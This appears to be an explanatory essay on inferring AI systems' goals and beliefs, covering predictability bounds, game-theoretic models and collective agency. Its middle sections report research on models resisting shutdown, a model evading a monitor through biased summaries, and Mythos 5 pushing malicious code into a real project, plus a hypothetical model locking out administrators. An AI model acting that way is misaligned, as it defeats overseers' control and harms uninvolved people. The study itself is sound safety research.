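The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Whether a patient recovers also depends on blood pressure, *Z*, which is either 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart.

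| Patient type | Z | Recovers with treatment 0? | Recovers with treatment 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 cures 60% of these patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Suppose we use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes *Z* at 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match every number in the table but give different cure rates for these new patients. In one, treatment 1 cures 80% of them and treatment 0 cures 20%. In the other, treatment 1 cures 40% and treatment 0 cures 80%. Nothing in the AI's past behaviour shows which model it uses, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose.

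They call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if we can rule out at least one decision, because every world model that fits the data makes some other decision better. It is *strongly predictable* if we can rule out all decisions but one. With only two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the decisions we rule out are the dangerous ones.

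Theorem 1 gives the exact condition when someone forces *Z* to the value *z* and the agent observes context *c*. It uses three numbers from the runs in which the agent took a given decision *d*. Let *p*_d be how often *Z* = *z* and the context was *c*, let *m*_d be the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *r*_d be how often *Z* had some other value. We can rule out decision *d*\* if and only if, for some other decision *d*,

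$$\frac{m_d\,p_d}{p_d+r_d} \;>\; \frac{m_{d^*}\,p_{d^*}+r_{d^*}}{p_{d^*}+r_{d^*}}$$

The medical AI has no context to observe, so *p*_d and *r*_d add up to 1. Its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, so *m*_d *p*_d is the share of all patients who have *Z* = *z* and recover. The condition simplifies to

$$m_d\,p_d - \left(m_{d^*}\,p_{d^*} + r_{d^*}\right) > 0$$

This compares the worst case for *d* with the best case for *d*\*. We know how patients who already had *Z* = 1 responded to each treatment. For the rest, we suppose that *d* would cure none of them once the drug had changed their blood pressure, and that *d*\* would cure them all. If *d* still does better, then *d*\* is not better than *d* under any world model that fits the data.

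In the example, 40% of patients have *Z* = 1. Treatment 1 cures all of them and treatment 0 cures half. The worst case for treatment 1 against treatment 0 is therefore 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, and the worst case for treatment 0 against treatment 1 is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Both are negative, so we can't rule out either treatment. The data still help, because without them both numbers would be −1. With the same cure rates, we could rule out treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of the original patients had *Z* = 1. In general, we can predict an agent's response better when the intervention changes less of what the agent is used to.

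### Other changes and weaker assumptions

Bellot and colleagues' other theorems cover different kinds of change and belief. Theorem 2 lets the observer combine data from several environments in which the agent is grounded, which can only tighten the bounds. Theorem 3 covers an agent that knows a mechanism has changed but not how. Both worst cases are then −1 whatever the data, so we can never rule out a decision. Theorem 4 adds information about how common each context is in the new environment. If the new patients are older and 90% of them have *Z* = 1, the bounds for a patient with *Z* = 1 improve, but not enough to rule out a decision.

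They also allow for an agent that is slightly wrong about the training environment, or that has learned to pursue its own idea of health instead of the measured recovery. For each treatment, the table gives a lower bound on how much better the agent thinks that treatment is than the other.

| Situation | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug fixes Z at 1, beliefs about training exact | −0.4 | −0.8 |
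| Same, but beliefs off by up to 0.1 (total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Same, but the AI counts at least 90% of recovered patients as healthy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Same, but with no known link between its idea of health and recovery | −1 | −1 |
| Older patients, 90% with Z = 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Unknown change | −1 | −1 |

Extra knowledge of the causal structure, such as which variables share hidden causes, narrows the bounds instead.

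The last two theorems are about what the AI believes about its own decisions. Theorem 5 concerns fairness, meaning that a person would have had the same expected outcome if they had belonged to a different group. Any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing that its decisions are perfectly fair, so we can never conclude from behaviour alone that it means to be unfair. We also can't conclude that it believes its decisions are close to fair.

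Theorem 6 concerns harm, meaning how much better off people would have been under a default decision. Behaviour narrows down the AI's estimate of harm more. With treatment 0 as the default, its estimate for treatment 1 must lie between 0 and 0.4, so it may believe that treatment 1 harms nobody, 40% of patients, or any share in between.

If the agent is not optimal, the negative results still hold, but a positive result can fail. If we can't rule out a decision even for a perfect optimiser whose utility we can see, we can't rule it out for an agent that makes mistakes. For the positive results, suppose an agent is soft-optimal, as MEG assumes, and chooses the better option 80% of the time when the difference in utility is as large as possible. When the difference is only 0.1, it chooses the worse option about 47% of the time, so a decision we had "ruled out" would be almost as common as the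 alternative. Bellot and colleagues suggest requiring the worst case to exceed some positive margin instead of zero, which makes the conclusion safer but lets us rule out fewer decisions.

Optimality also conflicts somewhat with the need for data on every decision, since an agent that always does what it thinks best never shows us what happens when it does otherwise. Bellot and colleagues suggest that the agent may have explored before it settled on a policy.

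### Were language models trying to survive?

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown so that they could finish a task. The models may have wanted to keep running, or they may have believed that the user most wanted the task finished. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published the same year, tests these explanations by changing the instructions.

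In Palisade's set-up, a model had to work through a series of maths problems. Partway through, it learned that its next request for a problem would shut down the machine it was running on. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when the instructions had told it to comply. The Google DeepMind researchers built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition. They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem straight away.

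| What the instructions or environment told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying with shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

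Trying to submit answers early also counted as non-compliance, so the first figure does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in all of the other 93% of runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with 500 runs each.

The last condition works like feeding the mouse before the experiment. Once a model has submitted its answers, staying on no longer helps with the task, so it would have a reason to resist shutdown if it valued its own survival, but not if it cared only about the task. The models complied fully in this condition, and the threat of replacement made no difference. Both results favour the simpler explanation, that the models cared only about the task.

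Gemini's written reasoning also suggested that completing the task was one of its goals. In the runs where it had a warning but did not comply, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish, or at least to avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these runs it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, compared with 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning. The researchers compare this with an escape room, where a player who is told that taking a key will end the game may assume that the puzzle is to get round the rule. A model with that belief could resist shutdown without intending to survive or disobey.

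Google DeepMind concludes that the environment provides little evidence of self-preservation for its own sake, but does not rule it out. A mild preference for staying on would produce the same results if the models cared more about following clear instructions. Even 1,000 compliant runs in a row are compatible with a resistance rate of up to about 0.3%. Palisade reported that its clarified instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind also tested Palisade's instructions and found them less effective than its own.

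One reader commented on the post that clear instructions don't remove the reasoning that leads a system to resist shutdown. The reader argued that staying on is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to resist shutdown whenever nothing tells it not to, and developers can't list every such case in advance. Someone replied that a goal is less dangerous when it comes from the instructions and other instructions can override it than when the model carries it from one situation to the next. The reader thought this difference mattered less, because a system that rediscovered the value of staying on in every new task would cause much the same trouble.

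I find both sides plausible because they answer different questions. The experiments are good evidence about why these models resisted in this environment, but the reader was asking how future systems with other goals will behave. MEG wouldn't settle this either, because it can't distinguish staying on as a final goal from staying on only as a means to finishing the task.

Another reader thought the instruction to comply was already clear enough. If someone told you to let them take your pen during a maths quiz, you wouldn't hide it. The same reader suggested giving a model a goal through further training instead of instructions, then testing whether it resisted a shutdown that conflicted with that goal. This would better test for a goal that the model has regardless of its instructions.

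*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but points out that most results for twelve of the models Palisade tested may be evidence against widespread resistance. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that behaviour resembling self-preservation can be a side effect of ordinary goal pursuit, even if nobody designed it.

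### Varying beliefs and instructions separately

The shutdown experiments worked because the researchers compared versions of the same situation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) recommends the same approach for deciding whether a model is deceiving someone. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it behaves the same way when the owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably not thinking about the owner's beliefs.

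Smith and colleagues describe an AI system that summarised loan applications and was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The system learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. The monitor did not catch this, but the behaviour could have been a deliberate plan or a reflex. They think a reflex is more likely in such a narrow task. They also warn that a prompt can change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts something it said in another conversation may be honestly reporting a belief that the new prompt gave it.

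We can change the mouse's belief by putting the cheese behind glass, and its goal by feeding it first. If we do both at once and the mouse stops going to the cheese, we won't know which change was responsible. The Google DeepMind study has a small problem of this kind. The instruction that raised compliance from 84% to 100% gave priority to the shutdown, but it also told the model to keep requesting problems. This was added because the model had sometimes stopped requesting them, believing that this was how to comply. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining how to comply rather than from changing the model's priorities.

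Changing what a model says it believes may also leave its behaviour unchanged. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. During the incident, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", so it might have attacked only because it believed they were simulated.

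To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its progress just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Once they had added about four, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

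If the mouse told us that the cheese was on the left and then went right, we would conclude that it didn't want cheese or that it didn't believe what it said. Similarly, Mythos 5 may have known that the maintainer was real but cared more about the task, or its answers may not have reflected the belief it acted on. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model's wish to finish the task shapes what it believes. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In one, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have one too.

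The calculation for the mouse treated the goal and the belief as independent, but we can't do that if the goal can shape the belief in this way. The replays were also simulated, so a model that said they were would have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think this undermines their main findings about Mythos 5, but it makes newer models harder to interpret. In a wider set of simulated tests, later Anthropic models attacked much less often but were more likely to suspect an alignment test. They may have attacked less because their goals had improved, or only because they were better at recognising tests.

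### What to report

When several combinations of goal and belief fit the evidence, an observer can report the probability of each instead of choosing one, and can then predict behaviour without first settling what the mouse wants. In the example where *q* was 0.2, the mouse had moved right and the probability that it wanted cheese was 0.32. If nothing changes, it will go right again with probability 0.68. If we now show it the cheese on the right, behind glass, the probability that it goes right falls to 0.39, because it most likely avoids cheese and now knows where the cheese is. An observer who had recorded only that the mouse tends to go right would not have predicted this drop.

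If we have no good reason to pick a particular value of *q* for the calculation, it is better to report bounds. For example, if we know only that *q* lies between 0.5 and 0.95, then after one move to the right, the probability that the mouse wants cheese is between 0.5 and 0.77. Bellot and colleagues' bounds don't require any probabilities for the different world models, but in their example the bounds are too wide to rule out either treatment. To narrow them, we need either stronger assumptions about the agent or experiments in conditions closer to those we want to predict.

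## What changes when other agents respond to the one being tested?

Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse to the grid, so that what each mouse gets can depend on what the other does. Mice A and B can both smell cheese at one end of the grid. They decide simultaneously, and each sees what the other decides. In the competitive version they race for the cheese, and in the cooperative version both benefit if either finds it.

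A causal influence diagram for a single agent treats everything except that agent's decisions as part of the environment. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this misdescribes mice that influence each other, and that models that could describe them properly require too much computation.

### Leaving the cheese to a rival

Suppose mouse A can go left, where there is a piece of cheese worth 4, or right, where there is a crumb worth 1. Mouse B always goes left and wins any race, so A gets nothing if it goes left too. We see A go right 80% of the time. If we take B into account, A seems to want food, because it can only get any by going right. If we ignore B, A seems to prefer the smaller reward.

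| Observer's diagram | Value of left to A | Value of right to A | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores B | 4 | 1 | −0.46 | 0.19 |
| Includes B | 0 | 1 | 1.39 | 0.19 |

An observer who ignores B sees a mouse that usually passes up the larger meal and concludes that it avoids food. Someone who includes B would conclude instead that A pursues food, and just as strongly. With only two moves, the best β adjusts to the size of the gap between their values, so the cheese being worth four times as much as the crumb doesn't affect the score. The usual score has no sign, so it can't reveal the mistake. In the signed version that MacDermott and colleagues mention, the observer who ignores B would get −0.19.

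The two observers also make opposite predictions about what A will do if we remove B. The one who ignored B still expects A to go right 80% of the time. The other expects A to go left 98% of the time, if A's β stays the same, because the cheese is now available.

Cooperation doesn't remove the problem. If the mice share what they find, A adds nothing by following B to the cheese but adds 1 by fetching the crumb, so going right is again the better choice. Rajcic and Søgaard say that A's utility does not depend on B's decision in the cooperative version, but it does if A benefits when B finds the cheese. Their description would fit two mice that each find and eat their own food. (An observer could also treat cooperating mice as a single agent, which raises problems of its own.)

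A language model might have the goal of blocking administrator access to its weights. If an administrator immediately reverses every change to the permissions, the model has little reason to make any. Its inaction is then weak evidence about what it would do unsupervised.

Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that leaving out other agents can ruin the test, but the observer can avoid this mistake without a theory of B's goals. MacDermott and colleagues' method needs only the results of running different policies in the environment. If B is in the grid during those runs, going left will earn A nothing.

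### Does the diagram contain a loop?

In Rajcic and Søgaard's diagram, the decisions of mice A and B influence each other, because each mouse sees what the other decides. We normally calculate the probability of a whole situation in a causal network by multiplying the probabilities of each variable given its causes. This doesn't work if two variables cause each other, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the problem becomes computationally intractable.

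However, the loop comes from an inconsistency in the example. If the mice really decide simultaneously, neither can base its decision on the other's, so there should be no arrow between the two decisions. If they do react to each other, each reaction is a new decision that comes later. Suppose the mice make first moves A₁ and B₁, see each other's move, and then make second moves A₂ and B₂. If S is the position of the cheese and T is who gets it, the probability of a whole run is

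$$P(S)\,P(A_1 \mid S)\,P(B_1 \mid S)\,P(A_2 \mid S, A_1, B_1)\,P(B_2 \mid S, A_1, B_1)\,P(T \mid S, A_1, A_2, B_1, B_2)$$

The loop is gone, but the mice may still need to reason about each other. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extends influence diagrams by assigning each decision and utility to an agent. The arrows in these diagrams never form a loop. Koller and Milch also draw a separate *relevance graph*, which links one decision to another if finding the best policy for the first requires knowing the policy used for the second. This graph can contain loops. The table adapts their examples to the mice, with each mouse making one move.

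| Situation | Does A need to know B's policy? | Does B need to know A's policy? |
|---|---|---|
| B sees A's move and knows where the cheese is | Yes | No |
| They move simultaneously and race | Yes | Yes |
| They move simultaneously, but only B is affected by the other's move | No | Yes |
| B sees A's move but can't smell the cheese | Yes | Yes |

The last row corresponds to Rajcic and Søgaard's example of a bluff. B sees A walk away from the cheese and has to decide whether A is trying to mislead it or just has a poor sense of smell. In Koller and Milch's version, a card game, one player sees a card and bets, and the other sees only the bet. The second player can't tell what the bet reveals about the card without knowing how the first decides whether to bet. This dependence remains even though the players move in turn. But it arises in the cheese example only if B can't smell exactly where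 the cheese is, since otherwise B can run there whatever A's reasons were.

When two decisions depend on each other in this way, game theorists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this approach requires us to assume perfect information and to choose between cooperation and competition. Multi-agent influence diagrams require neither. For example, *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) uses one to model a hiring algorithm that can observe whether applicants went to university but not whether they are hard-working. The diagrams also give each agent its own utility, so agents' interests can partly overlap. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) studies such a case in a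 foraging game, where an agent may or may not want the same kinds of fruit as its teammate.

### When the rival's policy is fixed, and when it isn't

We often don't need an equilibrium to score A. As Hammond and colleagues explain, fixing an agent's policy turns its decision into an ordinary chance variable. If B always goes left, we can treat B as part of the grid, like a trapdoor under the cheese. The same applies if B reacts to A's moves according to a fixed rule, or behaves randomly with known probabilities. MEG therefore has to assume that other agents' policies stay the same when we consider different policies for A. It doesn't have to assume that those agents leave A's utility unaffected, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest it does.

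That assumption fails if B learns from A's habits. Suppose B is no longer hungry and only wants to stop A from eating. A gets 4 if it reaches the cheese on the left alone, 1 if it reaches the crumb on the right alone, and nothing if both mice choose the same side. If A always chose the same side, B would learn to guard it. In the only equilibrium, A goes right 80% of the time and B guards the left 80% of the time.

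A now behaves as it did in the race. If we treat B's policy as fixed, going left gives A an expected payoff of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and going right gives it 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The moves are equally good, so the soft-optimal prediction gives each a probability of 0.5. The MEG score is therefore 0, even though A's policy is the best possible against a rival that learns.

We can recover A's goal by judging each policy after B has had time to adapt to it. If A goes left with probability *p*, B will guard whichever side leaves A with less, and A's expected utility is

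$$\min(1-p,\; 4p)$$

A random mouse has a success level of 0.5, because B learns to guard the cheese. A mouse that always chooses the same side has a success level of 0. Only a mouse that goes right exactly 80% of the time reaches 0.8. If we extend MEG's general definition to this case, the prediction for that level of success therefore matches A's behaviour, and the MEG score is 0.19.

This calculation requires knowing how B would respond to policies that A has never used. We could find out by letting B learn against many different opponents, which takes a lot of training, or we could assume that B responds optimally, which may be false. Both options are difficult when an AI system's opponents are people, such as security staff who change their defences after each incident.

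### Mice that model each other

Even if B's policy is fixed, A may not know it. A hungry mouse that wrongly expects B to stay away from the cheese will go left and get nothing, and we might conclude that it doesn't want food. To avoid this mistake, we need to consider what A believes about B.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to settings with more than one agent. In a POMDP, an agent can't see the full state of the world, so it acts on probabilities that it updates as it makes observations. In the paper's interactive POMDP, the agent also assigns probabilities to different models of the other agent. Some of these models are simple rules, such as choosing at random. Others describe the other agent as rational, with beliefs and preferences, which is what Dennett called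 taking the intentional stance. Those beliefs may include beliefs about the first agent and what it believes, and so on.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit how many levels deep agents can model each other, so that the nesting doesn't go on forever. A level-0 agent treats the other's actions as noise, a level-1 agent considers level-0 models of the other, and so on. They also assume that agents can't directly observe or change each other's models, so a mouse can mislead its rival only by doing something the rival can see.

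The depth of reasoning can change the behaviour completely. In the guarding game, suppose each mouse assumes that the other reasons exactly one level less deeply than it does itself, and that a level-0 mouse thinks the other is equally likely to choose either side. If A is hungry, it behaves as follows.

| A's level | Where A expects B to be | Where A goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either side | Left |
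| 1 | Left | Right |
| 2 | Left | Right |
| 3 | Right | Left |

If A goes right, it may want food and be reasoning at level 1 or 2. It may also want to avoid food and be reasoning at level 0, since the right then offers it less food on average. This resembles the earlier problem of inferring a goal without knowing the agent's beliefs, and a similar experiment can help. If we remove B and let A see that it's gone, a mouse that wants food will go left whatever its level of reasoning.

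Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prefer this approach to looking for equilibria because a game can have several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them. An equilibrium also doesn't specify what an agent should do if the others depart from it. However, their approach requires considering many models. If an agent considers at most *M* models at each level, solving a problem with *l* levels requires solving on the order of *M*^*l* ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that means about 100 for two levels and 100,000 for five.

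### Is the cost really prohibitive?

Rajcic and Søgaard support their claim of intractability by pointing out that the computation needed to solve multi-agent influence diagrams grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and that interactive POMDPs require more computation with each added level of reasoning. They take this as a reason to observe agents in simulations instead of trying to measure their goals.

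A particular problem can be much easier than these worst cases. Koller and Milch consider a road where each landowner must decide what to build. The owners' profits depend on what their immediate neighbours build, and they can see what already stands to the north. In the relevance graph, only the decisions of owners directly across the road from each other form loops. Koller and Milch's algorithm therefore solves the game one pair at a time, starting with the decisions that don't depend on any others. In 2001, it solved a game with 34 owners in about an hour and 21 minutes, although the full game tree would have had 3⁶⁸ endpoints, or about 3 × 10³². Even with four owners, the standard method would have needed a table with about 5 × 10²⁷ entries.

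Hammond and colleagues add that solving a game in these smaller parts is never slower than solving the equivalent game tree, and is often exponentially faster. It is no faster if every decision depends on every other. But our two mice have only one move each, so we can solve their games by hand, even with the loop.

The number of agents also affects how hard the test is to compute. On a grid of 40 squares, two mice can occupy 1,600 combinations of positions, which a computer can easily check one by one. Ten mice can occupy about 10¹⁶. If we treat nine of them as part of the environment, we don't have to solve for their policies, but exact planning for the tenth may still have to account for all their positions. MEG has the same difficulty in any large environment, including those without other agents.

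Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that solving an interactive POMDP, where agents' models of one another are nested to a limited depth, is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is limited, so nobody expects an efficient general method to exist. When the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every case. But both results also hold for ordinary single-agent POMDPs, so they aren't an objection to multi-agent testing in particular.

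Approximation makes some of these problems manageable. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) replaces the full set of possible beliefs with a random sample at each level. The paper tests this on a game in which two players listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. With 1,000 samples on a Pentium 4, one update of a player's beliefs took 0.33 seconds at level 1 and almost 12 minutes at level 2, compared with 85 seconds and 77 minutes for an older method that covered the possibilities with a regular grid. Even with sampling, level 2 remained very slow, and the total number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of levels.

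Deep nesting may rarely be necessary. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves cite evidence that people don't reason about each other beyond two or three levels. If a mouse reasons at level 1, we can predict what it will do without working out what it would do at level 10, though we first have to find out its level. An AI system, however, might reason more deeply than a person.

### Inferring goals from how agents play

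So far, we have tested a given goal for A. If we don't know what either mouse wants, we can try to work backwards from their behaviour to their payoffs. Economists do this with real agents, such as bidders in online auctions. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes a large literature on inferring how much these bidders value what they bid for. Some of this work assumes only that the bidders learn from experience well enough to avoid lasting regret, not that they have reached a Nash equilibrium.

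The main difficulty is often a lack of information rather than computing power. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of two hunters who can each hunt a stag or a hare. If we see both hunt the stag, and assume they are in equilibrium, we learn that neither would gain by switching to the hare alone, but nothing about their payoffs if both hunted the hare. Similarly, if A always takes the crumb while B takes the cheese, we learn that A prefers the crumb to losing a race, but not whether it would like the cheese. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) therefore studies how to recover every set of payoffs that fits the observed play. One set that always fits gives every outcome a payoff of zero, which describes agents that don't care what happens.

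Mistakes can help, because their frequency shows how much an agent prefers one option to another. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, study games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players are soft-optimal. Each player's choices follow the same formula as in MEG, given how the other behaves. In the guarding game, let *x* be the value of the cheese and *y* the value of the crumb, let *p* be how often A goes left and *q* how often B does, and suppose both mice have the same β. The formula then gives two equations:

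$$qy - (1-q)x = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad px - (1-p)y = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The left side of the first equation is how much better it is for A to go right than left, given B's behaviour. The right side is how much better going right would have to be to explain how often A does it. The second equation does the same for B's choice between guarding the left and the right. If β is 1 and we see A go left 48.9% of the time and B guard the left 80.9% of the time, the only solution is a cheese worth about 4 and a crumb worth about 1.

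These equations have a single solution unless *p* and *q* add up to 1, as they do when the mice play perfectly, at 20% and 80%. We can then work out only that the cheese is worth four times as much as the crumb. If we don't know β, we can also find only the ratio of the payoffs, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling both payoffs. This ratio is enough for MEG. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) addresses how to estimate payoffs and rationality together.

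Liao and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. If the players have *m* and *n* possible actions, their behaviour gives *m* + *n* − 2 equations. When the payoffs depend linearly on *d* unknown numbers, we can determine all of them if and only if *d* of the equations are independent. We had two unknowns because we already knew that A gets nothing when the mice meet. Without that knowledge, there would be four unknown payoffs and still only two equations, so many combinations of payoffs would fit. In such cases, Liao and colleagues' method estimates the whole set of combinations that fit. They also extend it to games with many steps.

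These results assume that the players are in the right kind of equilibrium, which real agents may reach only roughly or not at all. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) presents a method that searches for payoffs under which the observed behaviour is approximately an equilibrium across many situations. Freihaut and Ramponi cite earlier work showing that inferring payoffs is NP-hard when the game's structure is unknown, so we shouldn't expect a fast method that always works.

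An experimenter can avoid some of these difficulties by controlling B. Suppose we replace B with a robot that guards the left with a probability we choose, and give A time to learn what it does. Going left is worth more to A than going right as long as the robot guards the left less than 80% of the time. If A is a perfectly rational mouse, we can learn how much it values one side relative to the other only by finding the probability at which it switches sides. A soft-optimal mouse also gives us information at other probabilities, because the frequency of its choices changes gradually. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* that this kind of imperfect rationality makes it easier to learn what an agent wants from how it responds to another agent's chosen strategy. Because we control the robot, we also know the policy A is responding to, so we don't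 have to infer B's goal or solve for an equilibrium.

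## When can a goal be attributed to a group?

Suppose two mice share the icy grid. A scout sits in a cage and can smell the cheese, while a runner can move but can't smell. For each side, the scout signals a forecast of how likely the runner is to get the cheese if it goes there, and the runner goes to the side with the higher forecast. An experimenter trained both mice with sugar, rewarding the scout for accurate forecasts and the runner for choosing the higher one. Neither mouse cares about cheese, but the pair keeps getting it and follows it if we move it.

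Testing each mouse on its own can miss a goal that belongs to the pair. The runner scores highly on MEG for cheese as long as the scout's forecasts are accurate. But it follows false forecasts just as readily when they lead it away from the cheese, so we would rightly conclude that it doesn't want any. The scout makes the same careful forecasts even when the runner ignores them, so if anything here has the goal of getting cheese, it is the pair.

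A *collective agent* is a group whose joint behaviour we can predict well by treating it as one agent with one goal. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define this idea mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They are concerned that several simple AI systems could inadvertently form an agent with goals and abilities that none of them has alone.

### What philosophers ask of a group

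The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* entry describes John Searle's example of people in a park who run from all directions to a shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as part of a dance performance. They are acting together only in the performance, and Searle concludes that the difference lies in their intentions. A behavioural account can also distinguish the two cases if it includes how people would behave in other circumstances. If the rain stopped halfway, the people running for shelter would probably turn back, while the dancers would carry on.

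Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds shared intentions out of individual ones. Suppose two people intend to travel to Boston together. Each intends that they both go, and that they go partly because of the other's intention, which rules out forcing the other into the boot of a car. Each also intends that their plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way. Each keeps the intention only as long as the other does, and all this is largely out in the open. Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient but not necessary for acting together. The scout and the runner don't meet them, since neither intends that the two of them get the cheese.

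Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it has states that work like beliefs and goals and can act on them, even if its members don't share those states. Suppose three colleagues will take a train only if it is safe, quick and scenic. Each thinks it fails on a different one of these criteria, so all three would vote against taking it. But for each criterion, two of the three think the train meets it. If the group votes on each criterion separately and follows the results, it will take a train that every member thinks it should avoid.

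Critics reply that we can still explain such a group through its members, who may each be trying to keep its decisions consistent. Members can also vote strategically. The colleague who thinks the train is slow could stop the trip by also voting that it is unsafe. The group would then act on a belief that two of its three members reject.

Jørgensen and colleagues judge whether a group has a goal only by whether treating it as an agent predicts what it does, regardless of what its members intend. A school of fish could qualify, and so could a market whose buyers and sellers want different things. Explaining the parts doesn't make the pattern in the whole less real, as in Dennett's stockbroker example.

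### Finding agents by experiment

The definition builds on the work of Kenton and colleagues, who identify agents by how they adapt. They assign each variable in a causal model a *mechanism*, which specifies how the variable depends on its causes. For the single mouse on ice, the mechanism for its position is how often it slips, the mechanism for the outcome is how often the cheese is on each side, and the mechanism for its decision is its policy. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks which others respond. If the mouse changes its policy when the cheese moves, the experimenter adds an arrow from the outcome's mechanism to the policy.

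Two further experiments show what the mouse cares about. To test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, we make the cheese equally easy to get from anywhere. The mouse then stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means to the cheese. To check that the mouse was adapting for the sake of some effect, we remove all effects of its decision and see whether it still responds. Kenton and colleagues' method can therefore sometimes separate means from ends where MEG can't, if an experimenter can break the link between them.

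The scout and the runner are a version of an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses an action. The actor's utility is the reward the critic predicts for that action, and the critic's utility increases as its prediction gets closer to the actual reward. Kenton and colleagues' method correctly identifies two agents with different goals. If we change how actions affect the world, the critic changes its predictions, while the actor responds only to the new predictions.

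This leaves a puzzle, which Kenton and colleagues credit to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. A diagram with the critic as the only agent seems reasonable, but in it the system seems to have no incentive to influence the world or its reward, even though an actor-critic system does exactly that. Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram is wrong because the actor is an agent too. They also draw a simpler diagram, with a single agent that pursues the reward, but don't explain what justifies merging the two agents.

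### When one agent can replace several

Jørgensen and colleagues begin with what it means for any variable to be an agent. Given a utility function *U*, a *rationality relation* lists the policies that a rational agent could adopt in each set of circumstances. The variable is an agent with that utility function if its policy is always on the list. They mostly use *best responses*, the policies with the highest expected utility:

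$$\pi(c) \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi', c] \quad \text{for every } c$$

Here *c* is a setting of all the other mechanisms, including other agents' policies, and π(*c*) is the variable's resulting policy.

If the utility function *U* is constant, every policy is a best response, so anything counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if it behaves differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms, even when it observes the same thing. A system that always turns left fails this condition. But the condition doesn't restrict the utility function, so a mouse that changed its policy for no good reason would still count as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility function. An observer therefore has to rule out constant utility functions separately.

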